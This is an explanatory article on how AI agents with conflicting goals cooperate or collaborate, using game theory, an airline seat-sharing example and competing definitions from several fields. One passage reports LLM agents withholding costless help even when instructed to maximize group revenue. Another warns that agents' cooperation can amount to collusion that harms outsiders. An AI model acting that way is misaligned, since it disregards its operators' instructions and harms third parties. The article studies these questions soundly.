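# Cooperation and collaboration among AI agents with conflicting goals

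## Why agents with different goals need a reason to help each other

Cooperation among agents with conflicting goals is a subject in artificial intelligence, economics and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. An agent is a program or person that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a program or clerk that sells an airline's seats. The subject covers agents that act for different owners and could each do better with the others' help. An LLM agent chooses its actions using a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language.

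An agent's goal is whatever its choices serve. For the seat-selling program, that is the airline's profit. Game theorists compare outcomes by giving each one a payoff, a number that measures how well it serves a particular agent's goals. The same outcome usually has a different payoff for each agent, since a full aircraft is good for the airline that flies it but may not matter to another. Payoffs need not be selfish or measured in money. For an agent that buys food for a charity, they rise with the number of people it feeds. But another charity's agent has its own payoffs, and the two may compete for the same lorry.

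### One designer or several owners

In some systems, many agents share one objective. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding et al., 2026) describes MetaGPT, a software-writing system whose LLM agents take the roles of project manager, architect and developer. When the developer agent needs a specification, the architect agent supplies it, because the system's designer built both to produce one piece of software. If either agent is unhelpful, the designer can rewrite it.

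When agents have different owners, no one can change the instructions of all of them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) examine AI agents as market participants that search, negotiate and transact on behalf of people, whom economists call principals. The owner of a buying agent can change that agent's instructions but not the seller's. If the buying agent asks the seller's agent for help, helping may hurt the seller, so the buying agent's designer has to work out why the other agent would agree.

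For some years researchers could leave that problem aside, because distributed artificial intelligence, the field that divides a problem among several programs, began with agents that shared an aim. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) observed that virtually everyone in the field had assumed agents with identical or non-conflicting goals, and they named this the "benevolent agent assumption". Researchers asked how such agents could best help each other with a common task, or how they could avoid interfering with each other when they used the same resources. The agents passed on data and hypotheses, and carried out the tasks that other agents requested.

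The assumption suited work meant to get a job done faster, or to do a job that no single program could manage. It does not suit an automated secretary, one of the examples in the 1985 paper, which has to arrange a meeting with another secretary while representing its own employer's wishes. It also does not suit two autonomous vehicles from allied armies that meet in the field on different missions. Rosenschein and Genesereth therefore gave each agent its own payoffs and let the agents communicate and make binding promises. They found that communication let the agents coordinate some mutually beneficial actions that they could not have coordinated otherwise. In their own account, on a page about early multi-agent research at Hebrew University, the researchers describe expanding the field to include interactions among self-interested agents, meaning agents that act on their own goals.

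It is still fair to assume that agents are benevolent when one owner controls them all, as in MetaGPT, but it is a mistake to assume this in a system with several owners.

### Two airlines with spare seats

*On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997) reports a panel discussion in which one panellist, Norman, used two imaginary airlines to show how self-interested organisations come to cooperate. Air International flies between London and cities in Europe and North America, and GB Airlines flies between London and other British airports. Neither airline alone can take a passenger from Paris to Edinburgh, but together they can with little new investment, and each agrees to do so for its own profit. But a third company, Euro Jet, already flies from Paris to Edinburgh and will probably earn less on the route once the other two compete with it.

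In a simplified version of the case, two airlines each have a booking agent that decides whether to release spare seats to the other airline's passengers. The agents decide at the same time and will not meet again. Releasing seats costs an airline 1 in lost late sales and brings the other airline 2 from journeys it could not offer before. If neither releases seats, each earns 1 from its own passengers. These numbers are illustrative.

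An agent's payoff is therefore 1, minus 1 if it helps, plus 2 if the other helps. That gives four possible outcomes:

- If both help, each gets 1 − 1 + 2 = 2.
- If only Air International's agent helps, Air International gets 1 − 1 = 0 and GB Airlines gets 1 + 2 = 3.
- If only GB Airlines' agent helps, the payoffs are the other way round.
- If neither helps, each keeps its 1.

In the table below, the first number in each pair is Air International's payoff and the second is GB Airlines' (illustrative numbers).

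| | GB Airlines helps | GB Airlines refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Air International helps** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **Air International refuses** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), a set of tests for LLM agents, uses the same four pairs of payoffs.

### Why both agents refuse

If GB Airlines' agent helps, Air International gets 2 if its own agent helps and 3 if it refuses. If GB Airlines' agent refuses, Air International gets 0 if its agent helps and 1 if it refuses. Refusing is better by 1 either way, so Air International's agent does not need to guess what the other will do. In game theory terms, refusing strictly dominates helping. The same reasoning holds for GB Airlines' agent, so both refuse, and each airline earns 1 instead of the 2 it would have earned if both had helped.

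Mutual refusal is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, meaning the only set of choices from which neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If both agents help, either could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by refusing. If only one helps, the helper could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by refusing. If both refuse, an agent that switched to helping would fall from 1 to 0. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be a poor outcome for everyone involved.

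Mutual refusal is a poor outcome here because switching to mutual help would raise both payoffs from 1 to 2. That switch would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off. But both agents would have to switch together, and each does best by refusing while the other helps. Not every change that raises the total payoff is a Pareto improvement. If only GB Airlines' agent helps, it gets 0 and Air International's agent gets 3. Moving from there to mutual help would raise the total from 3 to 4, but Air International's payoff would drop from 3 to 2, so it would have grounds to object.

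A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not helping, yet all are better off if all help. For two agents in the airlines' position, this requires two conditions. The helper must lose something by helping, or nobody would have a motive to refuse. The recipient must also gain more than the helper loses, or mutual help would not make both better off. The airlines meet both conditions because the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 2. A designer who can estimate this loss and gain for a real system can tell whether it contains this kind of dilemma.

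Talking alone does not solve the problem. If GB Airlines' agent announces that it will release its seats but nothing binds it to do so, the payoffs stay the same. Air International's agent still gets 3 by refusing and 2 by helping, even if it believes the announcement. Promises work in Rosenschein and Genesereth's model because the rules force the agents to keep them. Other solutions also change the single meeting, for instance by having the same agents meet again.

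Now suppose that one company buys both airlines and gives both booking agents the same goal, to maximize the combined profit. Releasing seats costs the company 1 and earns it 2, so each release adds 1 to the total whatever the other agent does, and both agents help. The seats, passengers and costs are the same as before, but the dilemma is gone because one owner now bears the cost and collects the benefit. The early researchers had this situation in mind when they assumed that agents would be benevolent.

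Cooperation can fail even when only one side is tempted to exploit the other. Tewolde and colleagues also classify a trust game as a social dilemma. In this game, an investor decides whether to invest, and a partner decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each gets 10. If the partner keeps the returns, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets 0. If the investor doesn't invest and the partner would have kept the returns, both get 4. The investor would invest with a partner who shares, but keeping the returns is always better for the partner. An investor who sees this doesn't invest, so each gets 4 instead of 10.

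A larger group can face the same problem. In a three-player game from the same tests, a player who contributes to a common pool loses half a unit and gives each of the other two half a unit. Each player gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, but a player who is the only one to hold back gets 2. Tewolde and colleagues ran six recent language models through these games, and with no change to the rules, the models defected (refused to cooperate) throughout.

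### Common interest, mixed motives and pure opposition

Social dilemmas are part of a wider range of situations. The section *Multiagent Framework* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes this range as running from fully cooperative, where the agents share the same payoffs, to fully competitive, where one agent can win only when another loses. Most real cases fall in between. In the textbook's example, the owners of two neighbouring shops both want a clean and inviting street but compete for customers, and neither may care how the other arranges the shelves.

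The airlines' situation can fall anywhere on this range. Suppose their agents must choose one of two formats for exchanging passenger records, and either format serves both equally well as long as they pick the same one. This is a common-interest situation. The agents need to coordinate, which means fitting their actions together so that they do not clash, and a single message is enough because neither gains by misleading the other. Now suppose an airport has one landing slot left and must give it to one of the airlines. If the slot is all that matters, their interests are purely opposed. No Pareto improvement exists, so they have nothing to cooperate about. The spare seats are a mixed-motive case, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both airlines prefer mutual help to mutual refusal, but each would most like to receive help and give none.

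Pure conflict and pure common interest are rarer than they look. If the two airlines can spend money lobbying for the landing slot, both would gain if both spent less, so their motives are mixed. Rosenschein and Genesereth point out that even enemy vehicles may both benefit from avoiding combat for a while. They also note that robots building a space station together share one goal but can come into conflict over the details when fuel runs low.

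Hao and colleagues express this mixture as a formula. An agent's payoff is α times its private payoff plus (1 − α) times a payoff that the whole team shares, where α ranges from 0 to 1. If the team payoff is the airlines' combined earnings, helping lowers an agent's private payoff by 1 and raises the team's by 1, a net change of 1 − 2α. An agent therefore helps when α is below one half and refuses when it is above. The two agents of the merged company have α = 0, and those of the separate airlines have α = 1. Even the separate airlines' agents have mixed motives, because both earn more when both help than when both refuse. A design can start from that shared interest even when no agent gives any weight to the others' success.

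Buying and selling is also a mixed-motive activity, because both sides want a deal but disagree about the price. AI agents have begun to do it for people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents haggled over the belongings of 69 of the company's employees and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without asking the employees to approve any of them. The agents served different people but all ran on Anthropic's Claude models. Markets that mix agents from several companies need shared technical standards. The trade publication PYMNTS reported in November, in *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026), that rival AI companies were working together on protocols that would let their agents communicate.

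## How cooperation and collaboration have been defined

Researchers disagree about what cooperation and collaboration mean, and many use the words without defining them. In *Collaboration, coordination, and cooperation among organizations*, Castañer and Oliveira (2020) reviewed how nine leading management journals defined those three words between 1948 and 2017. They said in an interview that only 11 percent of the articles that used any of the words defined them (*Collaboration, Coordination and Cooperation Between Organizations*, Social Science Space, 2020). Definitions matter when judging a system of agents, because the same behaviour can count as cooperation under one definition and not under another.

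Five cases bring out the differences:

- A lorry leaves the middle lane of a motorway as a car comes up behind it. The lorry's driver has not seen the car and is only getting ready for the next exit.
- Two robots each build a tower from bricks of one colour. One robot passes the other a brick of the colour it needs.
- An agent has agreed to design a computer network but cannot survey the site, so it pays another agent to do the survey.
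- Two robots carry an object that neither could carry alone.
- The two airlines' booking agents release spare seats to each other, which raises each airline's payoff from 1 to 2 (illustrative numbers).

### Whether cooperation requires an intention

All the cases except the last come from the panel discussion in which Norman presented his two airlines. Three of the panellists offered definitions, and Doran and colleagues attribute most of the panellists' disagreements to the differences between these definitions.

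Franklin's definition was the widest. He held that agents can cooperate without meaning to, and gave the example of robots that gather pucks. Each robot moves in a straight line until it meets an obstacle, then backs off and heads another way. The robots seem to an observer to be working together, although each is only carrying out its own behaviour. Franklin excluded agents with unrelated agendas, such as one program that filters email and another that collects information from the web. He divided agents that set out to cooperate into those that communicate and those that only watch and react to each other, as lionesses do when hunting. Agents that communicate can plan jointly or negotiate, and he described negotiation as joint planning with some competition.

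Doran defined cooperation by what the agents' actions achieve. Agents cooperate if they have a common goal that none could reach alone and their actions tend to achieve it, as when two robots carry an object together. They also cooperate if their actions serve other agents' goals as well as their own. Doran's example is one robot passing a brick to another. Read literally, the definition requires both robots to help, but only one does in the example, which suggests that one-way help is enough. The goals can be implicit. An observer may treat two robots as having the goal of moving an object even if neither robot's program represents that goal.

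Under Norman's stricter definition, agents cooperate when they act together for a common purpose and a common benefit, and each intends to act together. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which two people are painting the same house. If neither knows about the other, or neither cares that the other is painting, they have the same purpose but do not cooperate. A robot that only follows built-in behaviours cannot form such an intention, so Norman concluded that these robots can coordinate effectively but cannot cooperate.

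These positions differ widely on the lorry example. The lorry driver changes lanes, which prepares them to leave the motorway and also lets the car pass. This serves both drivers' goals, so it fits Doran's definition, and it also resembles Franklin's unintended cooperation. Norman, however, used the case to argue that nobody can tell from outward behaviour alone whether agents are cooperating.

Dillenbourg (1999), in *What do you mean by 'collaborative learning'?*, similarly objects to calling accidental help collaboration. Some researchers use the word for robots that move at random, dropping pieces of wood and bumping into pieces that others have dropped, which may eventually bring all the wood to one place. Dillenbourg compares this to losing his car keys and having a thief find them and steal the car. His carelessness would have helped the thief, but the two would not have collaborated.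 They would have collaborated if he had handed over the keys to claim the insurance money. In his view, the robots would collaborate if one of them worked out where to drop a piece of wood so that another could carry it further.

Intention matters to a designer mostly because it affects what an agent will do next time. The lorry changes lanes when its exit is near, whether or not anyone is behind it. A driver who moves over because of the car would do so even with no exit nearby. But a program's intentions are hard to establish, and Doran's definition lets an evaluator work from a record of each agent's actions and goals.

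Doran, too, looked beyond behaviour and wanted designers to know what process inside an agent leads to its cooperative actions. Some agents react, while others compare combinations of their own and other agents' actions before choosing. An agent might also hold an explicit concept of cooperation and revise it with experience. A designer can build such a process in directly or let it develop through learning or through selection over many generations.

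He also used the tower-builders to show how cooperation can fail. The robots may be unable to move bricks of the other's colour, or able to move them but not detect them. They may be able to do both but not choose to help. Or they may pass bricks to each other but never finish the towers, because working out how to help takes too much time. An outside observer would see unfinished towers in every case, but changing how the robots choose their actions would not help a robot that cannot detect the bricks.

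Doran's definition includes the paid survey, because the surveyor earns its fee and the network designer gets its survey, so each serves the other's goal. Norman excluded it because the surveyor may know that the other agent wants to design a network, but does not have that goal itself. He would have counted the same work as cooperation if both agents belonged to one organisation and the survey served that organisation's goals. This makes his definition awkward for anyone interested in agents with different owners, since most of their dealings resemble the paid survey. The airlines in his own example do cooperate, because they negotiate an explicit agreement that commits both of them. The booking agents that choose at the same time and promise nothing would not meet his standard, even if both release their seats.

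### What it takes to act together

Norman drew on Bratman's 1992 paper *Shared Cooperative Activity*, which describes three features of such activity. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists them as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Mutual responsiveness means that each participant responds to the other's intentions and actions, and commitment to mutual support means that each is ready to help the other play its part.

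These features depend on each participant intending the joint activity itself, not only its own share of it. Bratman wanted a neutral description of that activity, such as "painting the house", because defining cooperation as intending "to cooperate in painting the house" would be circular. Hoffman finds this requirement somewhat superfluous.

The participants' more detailed plans must also fit together, or "mesh" in Bratman's term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes two people who both intend that they paint a house together but do not yet share an intention to paint it, because one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over. Each must also intend the plans to fit and be willing to adjust them, so matching colours by luck would not be enough. Each must know that these conditions hold and that the other knows this too. Bratman's later list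 of conditions, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, also requires each participant's intention to last only as long as the other's.

The philosopher John Searle gave an example of why intentions seem necessary here. Picnickers scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make exactly the same movements as dancers in a performance. The dancers are acting together and the picnickers are not, although the picnickers also avoid colliding.

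Bratman's conditions place strict requirements on agents' plans but much looser ones on their motives, which makes them useful for agents with conflicting goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of legislators from rival parties who pass a law together, each for reasons the other finds unacceptable. Other philosophers, such as Raimo Tuomela, require the members of a group to share reasons for what they do together. Even Bratman's more permissive view probably excludes some motives, since an agent that joins an activity only to gain control over its partner may not really be sharing it.

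Releasing spare seats does not meet Bratman's conditions, because Air International's agent is not committed to helping if GB Airlines' reservation system breaks down. If the airlines instead sold a single ticket from Paris to Edinburgh, each would have to plan its flight around the other's, and GB Airlines would have to help get the passenger to Edinburgh if the flight from Paris was late. This could be a shared cooperative activity even though each airline would take part only for its own profit.

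### Splitting the work or doing it together

Unlike Bratman, researchers who study how people learn in groups often need to separate cooperation from collaboration, and they usually do so by looking at how the partners divide the work. *The evolution of research on collaborative learning* (Dillenbourg, Baker and colleagues, 1996) adopts definitions from Jeremy Roschelle and Stephanie Teasley. In cooperative work, each person is responsible for part of the problem. Collaborators engage with each other throughout and make a "coordinated effort" to solve it together. Roschelle and Teasley add that collaborators keep trying to build and maintain a shared understanding of the problem.

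Dillenbourg illustrates the difference with two architects valuing two houses. If they cooperate, each values one house. One may measure the space room by room while the other works from the outside dimensions, and they compare results only at the end, to make the estimates consistent. If they collaborate, they talk while estimating. One suggests starting from the basement, which leads the other to measure room by room as well. The work is collaborative to the extent that the conversation changes each partner's reasoning, so exchanging many messages is not enough.

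People who work together on one problem still divide the work to some extent. Miyake found that the person with more to say about the current topic tends to do the task while the other watches and criticises. When two people share a computer, the one holding the mouse tends to carry out the steps while the other reflects on them. Dillenbourg calls this a horizontal division of labour, in which one partner works on the task and the other thinks about how they are doing it. The partners may swap roles every few minutes. In cooperation, the division is vertical, with independent subtasks that the partners usually fix at the start.

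This distinction is easy to understand but hard to measure. Dillenbourg concedes that anyone who looks closely enough can find some division of labour in any joint work, and he considers it a major challenge to find practical criteria for how closely interaction and reasoning are interwoven. He and his three co-authors on the 1996 chapter disagreed about whether the two words differ.

Roschelle and Teasley's definitions of cooperation and collaboration both assume that the partners share a problem, so neither applies to the lorry or to two airlines that each want to fill their own aircraft. The paid survey is closer to their idea of cooperation because the surveyor is responsible for one part of the work on the network.

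Dillenbourg, however, holds that partners have to negotiate a common goal rather than start with one, and that they probably have to revise it as they work. They often don't notice that their goals differ until they disagree about what to do next. In his example, two nurses and a physician working towards a new degree had different expectations of their joint project, because what they learned would affect each profession differently. He also expects collaborators to argue for their views rather than impose them by authority. His account of collaboration therefore suits agents with conflicting goals better than the phrase "common goal" might suggest.

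### Doing what no agent could do alone

Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, propose a set of definitions for robots, based on what the robots can do together. Robots cooperate if they intend, without hostility towards each other, to contribute to a shared goal or a set of related tasks. They coordinate if they also exchange information and use it to plan actions that depend on each other. They have "capability complementarity" if their combined abilities let them do something that no single robot could do. Collaboration requires cooperation, coordination and capability complementarity.

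The definitions are easiest to follow in a simplified warehouse, where identical robots share the goal of moving every package to a loading area. One robot can move a small package, but a medium package takes two robots and a large one takes three. This allows four cases:

- In cooperation alone, each robot chooses a package at random or takes whatever looks best to it. Several robots may go for the same small package, and the medium and large ones stay where they are.
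- In coordination, each robot broadcasts which package it intends to fetch. The robots choose different small packages and keep out of each other's way, but they still leave the larger ones behind.
- In capability complementarity without coordination, the robots choose separately but some happen to arrive at the same larger package and move it together.
- In collaboration, the robots share information and plan which of them will carry each package, including those that need two or three robots. They can clear the whole warehouse.

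Under this definition, receiving a message or sensing another robot counts as coordination only if it affects what the robot decides to do. Finishing faster does not make a group collaborative, and neither does sending a second robot as a backup if either could do the entire job. The group can count as collaborative, however, if the task requires success despite failures that no single robot could overcome. Karam and colleagues therefore apply the test to a specific task and its stated requirements, so two phases of the same job can receive different labels.

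The robot definition and Dillenbourg's conflict in some ordinary cases. Two architects who value a house together are collaborating in Dillenbourg's sense, but not in the robot sense if either could have valued it alone. With the ticket from Paris to Edinburgh, neither airline can carry the passenger the whole way, and they have to exchange schedules to plan the connection, so they are collaborating in the robot sense if they share the goal of offering the route. Dillenbourg would call this cooperation because each airline flies its own part of the journey. Norman did not count the paid survey as cooperation, but it arguably meets every condition for collaboration between robots, since the designer and the surveyor have related tasks and need each other's abilities.

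Karam and colleagues exclude hostile robots from their definitions, though they accept that robots with adversarial intentions might also clear the warehouse. This exclusion is reasonable for a fleet with a single operator, but it is harder to apply to agents that bargain, because they oppose each other on the price while both wanting the sale.

### Setting a goal, carrying it out and helping

Organisations that form alliances have a mixture of common and private interests, as do agents with different owners. Castañer and Oliveira compared how management journals define coordination, cooperation and collaboration. Attitudes, behaviour and outcomes appeared in the definitions of all three terms, so they could not be used to tell the terms apart. Castañer and Oliveira instead distinguished the terms by whether a goal is common to the partners or private to one of them, and whether the partners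 are still deciding on the goal or already working towards it.

The interview with Social Science Space defines coordination as jointly setting common goals and cooperation as implementing them. Collaboration is voluntarily helping a partner achieve the common goals or one of the partner's private goals. For example, the two airlines coordinate when they agree to offer a route from Paris to Edinburgh, and they cooperate when they fly the passengers. If Air International cancelled a flight and GB Airlines found hotel rooms for the stranded passengers, although the contract did not require it, GB Airlines would be collaborating.

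Castañer and Oliveira rejected an earlier proposal that collaboration is simply coordination plus cooperation, arguing that the word would then be unnecessary. The robot definition avoids this objection because it also requires combined abilities. Castañer and Oliveira's own definition usefully picks out the help that a contract leaves open, which they think holds partners together when a problem is complex and poorly defined. Surprisingly, it also implies that an agent that releases the spare seats without a contract is collaborating, not cooperating, because it is helping the other airline with a private goal. Whether such help is voluntary is debatable if the agent gives it only in the hope of getting something back.

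### Where the definitions clash

Karam and colleagues treat cooperation as the broadest of the three terms and collaboration as one kind of it. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LLM agents, reverses this by using collaboration as the general term and dividing it into cooperation, competition and "coopetition", a mixture of the two. Its examples of competition include two LLM agents that play rival restaurant managers and compete for 50 customers, and it describes these managers as having a collaboration channel. Coordination is the general term in a third scheme, by Huhns and Stephens. Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, report that this scheme treats cooperation as coordination among non-antagonistic agents and negotiation as coordination among competitive or self-interested agents.

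A more serious disagreement is over whether cooperation requires a shared goal. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, agents cooperate when they align their individual objectives with a collective goal. MetaGPT, the software-writing system with one designer, fits this well. The survey classifies negotiation between agents with conflicting interests as coopetition. Norman required a common purpose, and the robot definition requires a shared goal or at least related tasks. If a shared goal were strictly required, agents with conflicting goals could never cooperate, and the definition would exclude social dilemmas from the subject.

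Neither booking agent acts on a goal that the airlines share, because each gains by refusing. Someone who defends the requirement could reply that the airlines still share the goal of earning more than they would without each other, but this overlooks the temptation that makes cooperation difficult. Game theorists avoid the problem by using "cooperate" for the helpful move in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the agent's reasons. Nandi and Eliott point out that even a program that follows a fixed rule can then count as cooperating.

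The table below sets out the definitions and how each would classify two booking agents that both release seats without a prior agreement.

| Source | Cooperation | Collaboration | Both agents release seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roschelle and Teasley; Dillenbourg | Partners split a common task into parts | Partners work on one problem together | Neither, as they have no common task |
| Franklin | Agents work together, with or without intent | No separate definition | Cooperation |
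| Doran | Actions serve a common goal, or others' goals as well as the agent's own | No separate definition | Cooperation |
| Norman | Agents intend to act together for a common purpose and benefit | No separate definition | Not cooperation |
| Bratman | Agents respond to each other and commit to the activity and to mutual support | No separate definition | Not shared cooperative activity |
| Karam and colleagues | Agents intend, without hostility, to serve a shared goal or related tasks | Cooperation with coordination and combined abilities | Cooperation, if filling the two airlines' seats counts as related tasks |
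| Castañer and Oliveira | Partners carry out common goals | A partner voluntarily helps with common or private goals | Collaboration, if the help is voluntary |
| Tran and colleagues | Agents align their objectives with a shared goal | The general term, which includes competition | Coopetition, a type of collaboration |

### How loose terms can mislead

Nandi and Eliott argue that this confusion can cause practical harm. An observer sees agents whose actions fit together and describes them as cooperating. Because people associate cooperation with good will and moral behaviour, the observer then assumes that the agents have good intentions or values, when they may only be maximizing a score that their designer gave them. Nandi and Eliott compare this to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck, since the same behaviour can be interpreted in different ways.

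One of their examples is a group of robots harvesting a field. The robots seem cooperative because they all contribute to the same harvest, but each may be following a preset path that keeps it away from the others, without adapting to them. If so, the others would not take over the rows of a robot that broke down, although a farmer who had bought "cooperative" robots might reasonably expect them to. Nandi and Eliott raise a similar question about self-driving cars at a four-way stop, which might only follow the traffic rules or might have a mechanism for giving way to each other as the situation requires.

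The misunderstanding can also begin inside a project. A design document may call for agents that cooperate, but the finished program may only coordinate them, and the change is easy to miss if everyone uses one word for both. People may also expect a cooperative agent to make sacrifices for others with no guarantee of a return, as human morality sometimes demands. An agent that helps only when it gains from helping will disappoint them, even if it works as designed.

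Nandi and Eliott's argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often designers or users make the mistake. They cite experiments by Langer and colleagues indicating that the terms used for an algorithmic system can change how people judge it. This makes the first step of the argument plausible, but the further step, from "cooperative" to "morally good", still needs testing.

Nandi and Eliott call on researchers to develop a standard set of definitions, but offer none of their own. Others doubt that one set could suit everyone. The members of the 1996 panel thought it unlikely that everyone would accept any one definition, and they expected the field to end up with several types of cooperation. Dillenbourg did not look for a single correct definition of collaborative learning, and Karam and colleagues do not mean their terms to replace those of other authors. A teacher may want to know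 whether two pupils are reasoning together, while a warehouse engineer wants to know whether a package needs three robots, so they probably need different definitions. But using several definitions works only if authors state which one they mean, and most authors in the management journals did not.

### Working definitions for agents with conflicting goals

A definition for agents with different owners has to allow for cooperation without a shared goal. It should also distinguish ordinary mutual help from producing something together, which usually requires more planning and commitment. The following definitions do both, though a rival definition may be better for other purposes.

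- Cooperation means that agents, each with its own goals, act so that all do better than if each ignored the others.
- Collaboration is cooperation in which the agents jointly produce one outcome to which each is committed.
- Coordination keeps its earlier meaning of fitting actions together without clashes, whatever the motives.

The definition of cooperation compares what happens with what would have happened if each agent had ignored the others. If both booking agents release their seats, each airline gets 2 instead of 1, so they cooperate. If only one does, its airline gets 0, and it has helped the other without the two cooperating. The lorry driver ignored the car, so the lane change is no improvement on what would have happened anyway and does not count. The definition therefore excludes accidental help without requiring anyone to determine what an agent intended. The paid survey counts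 as cooperation because both sides gain from it.

Collaboration also needs a joint outcome, meaning a result that nobody can simply divide into separate contributions. The ticket from Paris to Edinburgh is a joint outcome if the airlines guarantee the connection. Each airline then depends on the other to keep the promise, and a passenger stranded in London has not received a useful half of what they paid for. Two robots with different owners also collaborate if both commit to carrying one heavy object. Like the rival legislators, the agents can commit to the outcome for different reasons.

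These definitions have some drawbacks. Nobody observes what would have happened if the agents had ignored each other, so an evaluator has to estimate it or run a separate test. Very unequal bargains also count as cooperation, as long as every agent gains something. Only the effects on the agents involved matter, so Air International and GB Airlines cooperate even if Euro Jet loses by it, and so do companies that secretly agree to raise their prices. Cooperation at the expense of others outside the group is collusion. Under this definition of cooperation, calling agents cooperative is not a compliment, which should make the mistake that Nandi and Eliott describe less likely.

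The rival definitions would classify some of these cases differently. Franklin and Doran would count the lorry as cooperating, and Doran would also include a robot that passes a single brick and gets nothing back. Norman would exclude the paid survey. Bratman's shared cooperative activity is closer to collaboration as defined here than to cooperation, but it also requires a commitment to help a partner in difficulty. Two agents can lack that commitment even when both want the joint outcome.

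Dillenbourg would reclassify the ticket from Paris to Edinburgh as cooperation, because each airline flies its own part of the route. Karam and colleagues would not call it collaboration when two agents write a contract together that either could have written alone. They also would not call it coordination when two enemy vehicles time their movements to avoid a crash, because they reserve that word for agents without hostile intentions. Castañer and Oliveira would call the airlines' agreement to offer the route coordination, even before anyone had planned a flight. Tran and colleagues would describe the two restaurant managers as collaborating while each tried to take the other's customers.

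## Deciding which of the two a task needs

A designer can choose between cooperation and collaboration, or decide that the agents should work alone, by answering four questions about the task:

1. What does each agent want, and what is its fallback, meaning what it gets if the agents reach no agreement?
2. Does any outcome leave every agent better off than its fallback?
3. How much does each agent gain by not helping?
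4. Can the agents divide the result into parts that someone can check separately?

### Goals and fallbacks

The goals to list are the ones the agents act on, which may differ from their owners' goals. If GB Airlines wants profit but its booking agent maximizes passenger numbers, a table of the airline's profits will predict the agent's choices badly.

An agent's fallback is the best it can do without the others. In the airlines' example, the fallback is worth 1 to each side and mutual help is worth 2 (illustrative numbers, like all the airline figures below). But if a third airline offers Air International a deal worth 2.5, Air International has no reason to accept 2 from GB Airlines. The designer should also check for collusion by noting who else the outcome affects, such as Euro Jet.

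Designers rarely know another owner's payoffs exactly. A rough estimate is often enough, because the answers to the next two questions mostly depend on which of two numbers is larger.

### The cost and benefit of helping

Let c be what an agent loses by helping and b what the other agent gains. If both airlines help, each gets 1 + b − c, which is more than the fallback of 1 whenever b is larger than c. An agent that refuses avoids losing c, whatever the other agent does. In the table, b stays at 2 and c varies.

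| Cost c | Both help | Agent helps alone | Agent refuses, other helps | Neither helps | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | Helping pays the helper |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | The helper is indifferent |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Social dilemma |
| 1.9 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 3 | 1 | Social dilemma with little to gain |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 | Helping wastes value |

The cost is negative if, for example, the other airline's passengers spend more on luggage than the airline loses in late sales. Each agent then releases its seats out of self-interest. Biologists call this by-product mutualism, and *Game theory in biology* gives the example of an animal that joins a flock for its own safety and makes its neighbours safer too. The animals don't have to guard against cheating. The designer only has to make sure the agents notice the gain.

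If the seats would otherwise fly empty, c is zero. An agent that cares only about its own airline then has no reason either to help or to refuse, so a small bonus is enough to make it help. Designers can't rely on goodwill instead, because *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found that some LLM agents withheld free help even when instructed to maximize the group's revenue.

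When c is between zero and b, the agents face a social dilemma, which can be mild or severe. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) measure its severity by supposing that each agent gives the other a fixed share of its payoff, then finding how much each can keep before refusing to help becomes attractive again. With two agents the limit is b/(b + c). The airlines could each keep up to two-thirds of their profit when c is 1, but only just over half when c is 1.9. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) instead calculate the smallest multiple of the group's total payoff that each agent would have to add to its own for mutual help to become an equilibrium. For two agents this is c/(b − c), which is 1 when c is 1 and 19 when c is 1.9.

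Adding agents can weaken or strengthen the dilemma. If each release brought 2 to each of two other airlines, Apt and Schäfer's measure would fall from 1 to one-third, because the same sacrifice would do twice as much good. If the two others had to split a benefit of 2, the share each airline could keep would drop from two-thirds to one-half.

When c equals b, helping only moves value from one agent to the other. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) points out that even in a repeated game, no strategy can then make helping a best reply, no matter how many past rounds it takes into account. When c is greater than b, helping destroys value. In a holiday week when late bookers pay high fares, a release might cost one airline 3 and bring the other 2. If a designer made both agents help, each owner would then get 0 instead of 1.

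Costs and benefits may also differ between the agents. Suppose Air International's release costs it 1 and brings GB Airlines 4, while GB Airlines' release costs it 3 and brings Air International only 2. GB Airlines' release costs more than it brings, but a swap still gives each airline 2, compared with 1 if neither releases seats. A better arrangement is for only Air International to release seats and for GB Airlines to pay it 2, which gives Air International 2 and GB Airlines 3.

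### When two numbers are not enough

The classification assumes that the effects of one agent's help on both agents do not depend on what the other does. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) shows that when effects simply add up like this, the game is either a prisoner's dilemma or a "harmony game", in which helping benefits the helper. When they do not, the designer has to write out the whole payoff table.

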